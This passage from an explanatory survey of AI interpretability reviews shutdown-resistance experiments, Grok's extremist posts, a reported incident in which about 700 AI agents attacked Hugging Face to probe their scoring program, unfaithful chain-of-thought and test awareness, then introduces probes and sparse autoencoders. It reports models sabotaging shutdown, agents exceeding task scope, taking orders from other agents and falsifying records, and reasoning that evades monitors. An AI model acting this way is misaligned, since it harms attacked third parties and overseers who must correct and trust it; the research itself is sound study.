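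In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The user's message told the model to keep requesting problems until it received the message "Done", and then to submit its answers. When the model requested the third problem, it was told that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if its next action was to request another problem, and ran each version 1,000 times.

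| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Added warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

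The strict measure counted the other 93% of runs as failures, including many in which the model tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the files involved, but did not sabotage the shutdown. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. After the warning, the remaining failures included attempts to rename the shutdown file or make it impossible to run.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model was trying to finish its task and did not know which instruction took priority. The model's written reasoning gave this explanation whenever it failed to comply after the warning, though the next section discusses whether such reasoning can be trusted. o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions. The researchers did not claim to have ruled out a wish for self-preservation, but they argued that this environment could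 provide little evidence of one because small changes in wording had such large effects.

The last row of the table is the best evidence for their account. The researchers kept the original wording but removed the conflict between the shutdown and the unfinished work, and the resistance disappeared. The third row is harder to interpret because they changed two things at once. They had noticed that the model sometimes made no request, apparently treating this as the way to accept the shutdown, so they told it to keep requesting problems. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from that clarification rather than from the statement about priority.

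Palisade's researchers agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task and said they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. But they did not accept that unclear instructions explained all of the resistance. While Rajamanoharan and Nanda were preparing their post, Palisade published a follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which included a prompt saying that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced the resistance but did not end it. Resistance increased when Palisade moved the instructions from the user's message to the developer's, which models should normally treat as having more authority. Palisade also tested more difficult problems, because one model's reasoning had described the originals as simple, and found almost no difference.

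When Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment, the prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. This supports their view that wording matters a great deal, but also Palisade's broader objection that, with enough searching, somebody can probably find a prompt that removes almost any particular behaviour. It therefore matters how hard each side searched, and Palisade's researchers said they had found the resistance on about their second attempt. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar result for a model controlling a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

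An instruction that overrides a tendency also doesn't show that the tendency was absent. The model may have worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but given that less weight than an explicit order. The same reasoning could then cause problems in situations that no instruction covered, though it would be less serious than a goal the model brought to every conversation, because developers could control it by stating their priorities. The experiments make an unfinished task a likely cause of the resistance in this environment, but they don't show how the model weighs one instruction against another, or why training made it do so.

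### Grok's extremist posts

Companies use the same method when a model produces bad outputs in public. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Two days later, Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had recently changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She thought that Grok's training and the material it collected had probably also played a role. She could see that the instructions had changed before the posts appeared, but as an outsider she could not reverse the change and see what happened.

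xAI could do that. Its apology, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes it, blamed an update containing outdated code, which had made Grok susceptible to other people's posts on X, including extremist ones. The company said that the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It then named three lines in the instructions, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. The line that Czopek had quoted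 was not among them.

If xAI did its tests well, the three lines explain why Grok behaved differently that day than the week before. To check this, outsiders would need the prompts and the rate of extremist replies with and without each line. They would also want to know whether one line was enough or all three were needed.

The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is right if it means that the weights had not changed. But the model was still part of the cause, because its weights turned those instructions and the posts Grok was reading into praise for Hitler, and a different model might have refused. xAI named the part of the cause that had changed, which is what an engineer needs to know to stop Grok from writing such posts. Finding out why Grok was more easily led into extremism than another chatbot, if it was, would require giving both the same instructions and comparing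 their outputs.

### The Hugging Face incident

A year later, investigators faced a harder case because they had an enormous amount of text but could not repeat the events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent here is a model that works on a task over many steps by running programs and reading the results. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

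METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. For the question of motive, they had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they found. An agent could have several:

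| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that scored the tests, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent was supposed to attack in its test | 25 |
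| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

The sequence of events supports this better than the labels do. The agents had already found a general way to work out the answers to their tests. But their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Stolen answers would therefore have seemed of little use to them, while information about the scoring would have seemed valuable. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

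METR said its account of the motives was uncertain. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and they considered the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the readers had misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small and obvious trial.

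METR also could not run a counterfactual test on the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Many of the agents had tests that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR thinks this drove them to look for ways to cheat. With access to the model, METR could have checked this directly by giving it only solvable tests, or telling it that nobody would read its transcripts, and seeing whether it still joined an attack. Instead, METR could only look for natural variations in the record. One leading agent seemed to abandon the attack when it failed to find a link to the machines that ran its test, which fits METR's explanation. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have used up the computation it was allowed.

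The agents' reasons at the time also don't explain why they were willing to act on them. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but most carried on. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from the message board. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

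### What behaviour cannot reveal

Two models can give the same outputs on every tested input and still compute them differently, as the parentheses models in the previous section did. The researchers could tell counting from nesting because they had designed the task and knew which strings would separate the two rules. For a large language model, nobody has a list of the possible rules. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

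Running one prompt many times doesn't solve this problem. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it would fail less than about 0.3% of the time, but only on that exact prompt. Palisade's experience suggests that rewording the instructions can change the failure rate a lot.

Even testing every possible input cannot distinguish some mechanisms, because they always produce the same outputs. For example, one program might add two numbers by carrying digits, and another by looking up the answer in a table that covers every permitted pair of numbers. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the sums, but it matters to anyone who wants to modify the program, because changing one table entry affects one sum, while changing the carrying rule affects many.

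A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the shutdown study, Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after the added warning. Because these figures cover only the failures, they can't show whether the suspicion made Gemini less likely to comply. But they make it harder to say what Gemini would have done if the shutdown had seemed real. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason why safety measures based on behaviour may fail.

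Counterfactual tests are poorly suited to detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Their strength is that they change one element and hold everything else fixed, but if every version of the prompt looks like a test, they hold the model's recognition of the test fixed too. Researchers can look for signs of recognition inside the network, as a later section describes. They can also make the scenario more realistic, but without looking inside the network they have to guess which details give the test away. For example, the threat to wipe and replace Gemini raised the stakes but may also have made the scenario less believable. The 100% compliance rate could mean that the model had no wish to survive or that it did not believe the threat.

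## The model's own explanation of its answer

In the shutdown experiments, Gemini's written reasoning attributed its failures to comply to an effort to finish the task. METR's account of the Hugging Face agents' motives also relied heavily on what the agents wrote while working. A model's own explanation is the easiest to get, since anyone can ask for it in an ordinary chat window. But a model can give three kinds of account, and each needs separate evidence.

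A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might write that Sydney is the largest city but not the seat of government, and then answer "Canberra". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain can help cause the answer. The model gives an after-the-fact explanation when it is later asked a question such as "Why did you say Canberra?", so that explanation can't have caused the answer. A report on an internal state describes the network's activations, such as whether the idea of Sydney was active while the model read the question.

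Any of these can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model computed. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. It can include something that was not part of the model's reasoning, or leave out something that causally affected the answer. Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence in the chain may still be true.

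### Why training does not make explanations faithful

In the first stage of training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token of existing text. Much of that text consists of people explaining their decisions, so the model learns what a good explanation looks like. But the loss doesn't compare an explanation with the network's activations. Later training rewards answers that human raters find helpful, and the raters can't see the activations either. Barez and colleagues warn that this can encourage confabulation, a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. For example, a model that has memorised an answer may write out a derivation it never used.

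A model's explanation of its answer can be compared with a person's explanation of a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give mistaken accounts of why they chose as they did.

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, often by rewarding correct final answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, two chains that end in the same answer get the same reward, even if only one mentions what the model relied on. This training favours chains that help the model reach the right answer, whether or not they accurately record how it did so.

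A model's explanation of an earlier answer could in principle draw on the computation that produced the answer. When the model processes the question "Why did you say Canberra?", its attention heads can use the keys and values from earlier positions, which carry information about what it computed there. But the model can also produce a convincing explanation from the visible conversation alone, as a different model could if given the same text. In one case (described in a later section), the method a model gave for doing arithmetic differed from the one researchers traced inside it.

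Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined a sample of papers that used chains of thought and found that about a quarter presented this reasoning as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, the share was 38%.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To catch an omission, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, and one way to know is to plant the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by arranging the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), such features systematically influenced the answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never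 mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not more likely to be honest. Training that rewarded correct outcomes improved disclosure modestly and then stopped helping. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

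Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint. It then answered the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, which Young had picked at random. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted it as influenced, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The result is a disclosure rate:

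disclosure rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

The overall rate was 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers, but it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model size explained little of the difference. The rate also depended on the type of hint and the method of judging. Young tried a second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

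| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
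| Somebody had got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The second method counted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 classified chains by whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many chains presumably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as independently reasoned. That counts as disclosure if the question is whether the chain mentions the hint, but not if the question is whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

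DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A disclosure rate should therefore be reported with the hints and judge used to measure it, rather than as a fixed property of the model.

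Young also found that users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgments, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but brevity may account for part of it, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

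A changed answer also doesn't prove that the hint changed it. A model that guesses at random among four options will switch from another option to the hinted one about 19% of the time (¾ × ¼), even if the hint has no effect. Counting these cases makes the model look less faithful than it is, because there was no influence for its reasoning to mention. Young reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero, but adding any text to a prompt can still change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

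*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a different objection, that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this might work. A long solution involves many small choices, such as which fact to consider next, and a hint can nudge these choices while every step remains plausible. The written steps may then have helped produce the answer, but they don't explain why the model chose the hinted option over the one it had picked before.

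There is also evidence of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separately asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both, giving a superficially coherent argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the contradiction suggests that something other than the stated facts favoured a yes. The researchers found that reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

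### When the model needs the written steps

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, because it can read the hint and raise the score of "A" within one forward pass. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as a direct path from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information instead goes from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer. If a task is too hard for the direct path, the model has to use the chain, and the relevant steps should be more likely to appear there.

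METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers used maths problems with whole-number answers that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. They then added clues, one of which gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. If a model that couldn't solve the problem now answered 4,056, it had almost certainly used the clue.

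For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model gave to the answer the clue pointed to when it had to respond immediately. METR classified a clue as requiring a chain of thought if this probability was 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its reasoning steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a lenient standard. METR gives the example of a chain that describes a calculation as seen in a dream, then works through the calculation that the clue required. The chain passes because the steps are visible, although it misstates where they came from. When METR checked only whether the chain acknowledged the model's use of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues. METR had also written an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them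 more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledged that this prompt might have made the models mention the clues more often than usual.

METR then tested whether a reader of the chain could tell that the model had used a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. o3 flagged 99.3% of the solutions that relied on a clue and 3.8% of those that did not. These are good results for a test with similar numbers of each. But if only one solution in 1,000 relied on a clue, the same error rates would produce about 38 false alarms for each real case.

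Dhoot found the same difference between easy and hard hints in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which tested 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without disclosure well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to that rate. Such tests may be getting harder to run. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes the view that they have become useless, but quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used clues much less often than earlier models. The cases in which models still use clues may be unusual.

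Researchers can also test how the chain affects the answer by changing the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal by task. To investigate why, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step in its chain, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. For Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school maths, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

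The main experiment changed numbers and operations in the school maths but inserted false statements in the other two tasks, so Jia and Mu swapped the two kinds of alteration. False statements in the school maths produced wrong answers in only 6.5% of continuations, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic produced them in 64.5%. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of alteration. A second ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar pattern, but in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, fewer errors carried through to the answer and the tasks differed less.

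The cases where the model recovered are harder to interpret. The share of recoveries that Jia and Mu counted as silent, rather than as explicit corrections, ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they instructed the judge. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the original chain had no effect, because the model could have worked out the rest again from the question and the earlier steps, which were still in the input. The errors that did spread show that the model's later computation used the altered text, but not that the original text accurately described what the network had been doing when it wrote it, and Jia and Mu don't claim that it did.

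In newer models, the chain of thought may also become less useful for detecting misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's monitorability, or how well its written reasoning reveals what it is doing, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. OpenAI based the monitorability finding largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade its monitors. The finding weakens the case for treating a chain with no sign of misconduct as proof that none occurred, though it doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

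### Can a model report on its internal states?

A report on an internal state is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what state the model was in. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by putting a known concept into the activations. To find a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

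v(dust) = h(dust) − average h(other words).

Lindsey then added a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model responded to a prompt. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A model can describe itself accurately without consulting any internal state. For example, it may say it is a transformer because training taught it to. Lindsey therefore also required the state to cause the report through an internal route, so that the model could not work out the concept by reading its own earlier output. The model also had to represent the fact that it was in that state, because an injected vector might simply push it to say "dust", which would not be evidence of self-knowledge. To reduce this problem, Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported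 an injected thought before naming it. This is indirect evidence and does not identify the representation.

With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. No production model reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. These control trials matter because a model that always claimed to detect something would also succeed whenever it happened to name the right word. Some versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, and models without any later training did no better with an injection than without one.

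Lindsey also checked whether the vectors just made the model say yes, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions. In another version of the test, Lindsey asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention "dust" without claiming an injection. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, close to the original result.

The failures were often strange. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Successful reports contained details that nobody could verify, such as a sense that the thought was unnaturally intense. The experiment supports the parts of these reports that say a thought was detected and name the concept, but the rest may be confabulation.

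Lindsey also tested how a model explains a reply after giving it. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant the reply and gave a reason, even though the word had still been inserted. The model's explanation therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

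These abilities depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Citing Hahami and colleagues (2026), Barez and colleagues write that models can show very different introspective abilities when researchers reword similar questions, and may tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the question contains. A prompt that describes thought injection at length may therefore help a model report a real state, or may just lead it to confirm the description. Trials without an injection can separate these possibilities, but researchers have to repeat them for each new wording.

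### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-reports, developers could add training that does. Binder and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Looking Inward* (2025). They studied whether models can learn to predict their own behaviour, and argued that models do so through privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. Sceptics reply that a model could make such predictions from general patterns, without examining itself.

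In one task from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether the answer would change, and to what. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same information about Qwen.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Completely correct about removing the hint | Completely correct about changing an activation |
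|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers chose the questions so that about half the answers changed. Training evidently taught it a great deal, and its advantage over Llama supports the idea of privileged access. But the trained copy explained the original Qwen, not the new model that training produced. In a third task, describing what activates particular features of Llama-3.1-8B, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, which closely related models can share. Researchers have also trained separate systems to describe another model's activations, which the next section covers.

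Li, Guo and colleagues caution that people must still validate such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A trained explainer can also be wrong in a new situation, and readers can't tell this from its fluent answer.

### Checking a self-report

A self-report is useful if it suggests a test. Suppose a model rejects a job application in 80% of runs and gives the applicant's lack of experience as the reason. If adding five years of experience lowers the rejection rate only to 78%, but changing the applicant's postcode lowers it to 35%, the explanation has both faults described earlier, because it names a factor that hardly mattered and leaves out one that did. The first result alone would not show that experience hardly mattered, since a second reason for rejection could have hidden its effect, just as either of two clues was enough to produce "Canberra".

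Barez and colleagues recommend doing the same kind of check inside the network. If the model's explanation is that it used a certain fact, researchers can look for that fact in its activations, change it, and see whether the output changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues also recommend asking the question in several wordings and comparing the replies. If the replies contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though the model may also give the same confabulation every time. If the model gives a confidence level with each explanation, researchers can check whether those levels are accurate. About 80% of the explanations given with 80% confidence should pass the tests.

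A denial is much harder to check. A model's statement that it has no hidden objective doesn't identify a particular input or activation that researchers could change to test it, and Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports can't show that deceptive reasoning is absent. Self-reports are more useful for suggesting causes to test, such as the unfinished task mentioned in Gemini's reasoning.

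## Reading what internal states represent

When a model denies that it suspected a test, researchers who have the weights can compare the denial with the model's activations. But each activation from a large model is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. Several methods now translate these lists into concepts that people can read, and most of them assume that networks store information in a particular way.

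### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is in Spanish". The common assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that a vector extends further in that direction when the feature is stronger. An activation x is then a weighted sum,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is a direction of length 1 and each a is the strength of one feature, which is zero when the feature is absent.

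If each feature had its own entry in the vector, activations would be easy to read, but a network could represent only as many features as the vector has entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by letting the features' directions overlap. This works if only a few features are active at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues.

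Two dimensions are enough to show how. Suppose a network has vectors with two entries and has to represent three features: Spanish, legal language and rhyme. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

Spanish = (1, 0), legal = (−0.5, 0.87), rhyme = (−0.5, −0.87).

We read a feature by taking the product of the activation and the feature's direction, as in attention, and counting negative results as zero. If only Spanish is present, with a strength of 1, the activation is (1, 0). The three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the reading is correct. If Spanish and legal language are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The reading is correct about which features are present, but gives half their true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of positions, two or more appear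 together in only about three of every 10,000 positions.

Features interfere far less in larger networks, which have more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, compared with 0.5 in the example. Superposition also explains why researchers rarely learn much from a single entry of an activation. In the example, the first entry changes with all three features. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated properties polysemantic.

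*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions research suggesting that networks do not represent every feature as a single direction.

### Probes

Researchers who know which property they are looking for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. To build one for Spanish, they might run the model on 10,000 passages, half of them in Spanish, and record the activation h at the last token of each passage in one layer. A linear probe then computes

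p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the passage is in Spanish. Training adjusts the direction w and the number b until p is high for the Spanish passages and low for the others, and leaves the model's own weights alone. If w·h + b is 2 for a new passage, the probe gives a probability of about 0.88. The researchers then measure its accuracy on passages they did not use in training.

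High accuracy has several possible explanations. If most of the Spanish passages were recipes, the probe may have learned to detect recipes. A probe with many parameters may also have learned to do the task itself, using activations that contain little more than the identity of each word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. In a control task, the researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

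selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task is weaker evidence about the model than one that scores 92% and 60%.

Even a selective probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers compute the score of a token as 3h₁. A probe could read h₂ perfectly, but changing h₂ would have no effect on the score. The probe's accuracy depends only on how the activation relates to the label, not on how the later layers use the activation.

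### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that produces a list of candidate features without labelled examples. Researchers train it to copy activations by way of a large set of units, most of which have to be zero at any one time. For an activation x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

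The first step, the encoder, gives each unit a strength, with ReLU replacing negative numbers by zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that unit's direction and adds up the results to get the copy x̂. The standard training loss, as Korznikov and colleagues give it, is the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose.

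Suppose the activation is (2, 0). An autoencoder with a unit for the direction (1, 0) can copy it with a strength of 2. Another might have units for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and would need a strength of 1.67 on each. Both copies are exact, but the strengths total 2 with one unit and 3.33 with two, so the penalty is smaller for the single unit. If the network represents Spanish as (1, 0), training has found the right feature. But the penalty makes strengths too small. With λ at 0.2, the loss is lowest when the strength is 1.9 rather than 2. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, a method called TopK.

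These autoencoders are large. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 numbers in each activation, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 units, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. That is too many units to label by hand, so researchers usually collect passages that strongly activate a unit and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the unit. In a variant called fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit.

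A label such as "legal citations" summarises when a unit is active, and a high score means that the label predicts that activity well. The score is not evidence of how the rest of the network uses the unit's direction.

The units an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it has. Paulo and Belrose describe feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one unit with several more specific ones. A unit for legal language might become separate units for contracts, statutes and court rulings. In a related problem called absorption, a unit for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific unit already covers that word. The label "starts with L" would fit the unit's strongest examples, but someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the first letter of "lion".

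### New seeds and random networks

If autoencoders discover features that already exist in a model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired each unit in one autoencoder with a unit in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two units' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0.) Only 42% of units were shared for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained autoencoders on the Pythia model with nine different seeds, about 35% of the units in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

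Many of the unshared units had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in the detection test. The unit matched to it in the second autoencoder was almost unrelated. A unit that makes sense to a reader may be missing from the next training run. Autoencoders trained with the older penalty shared more units across training runs than TopK ones did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

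*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined the disagreement more closely with 96 autoencoders for GPT-2, a small, old model. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model and autoencoders differed and the matching rule considered only the decoder. Most units reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the copied activations or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones.

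The unstable units together covered much the same region of activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not just noise. We can describe a location as one mile east and one mile north of a town, or as 1.4 miles north-east. Both descriptions are right, and neither uses the map's "real" directions. In regions like this, there may be good evidence that a network represents something even though the evidence for any one unit is poor.

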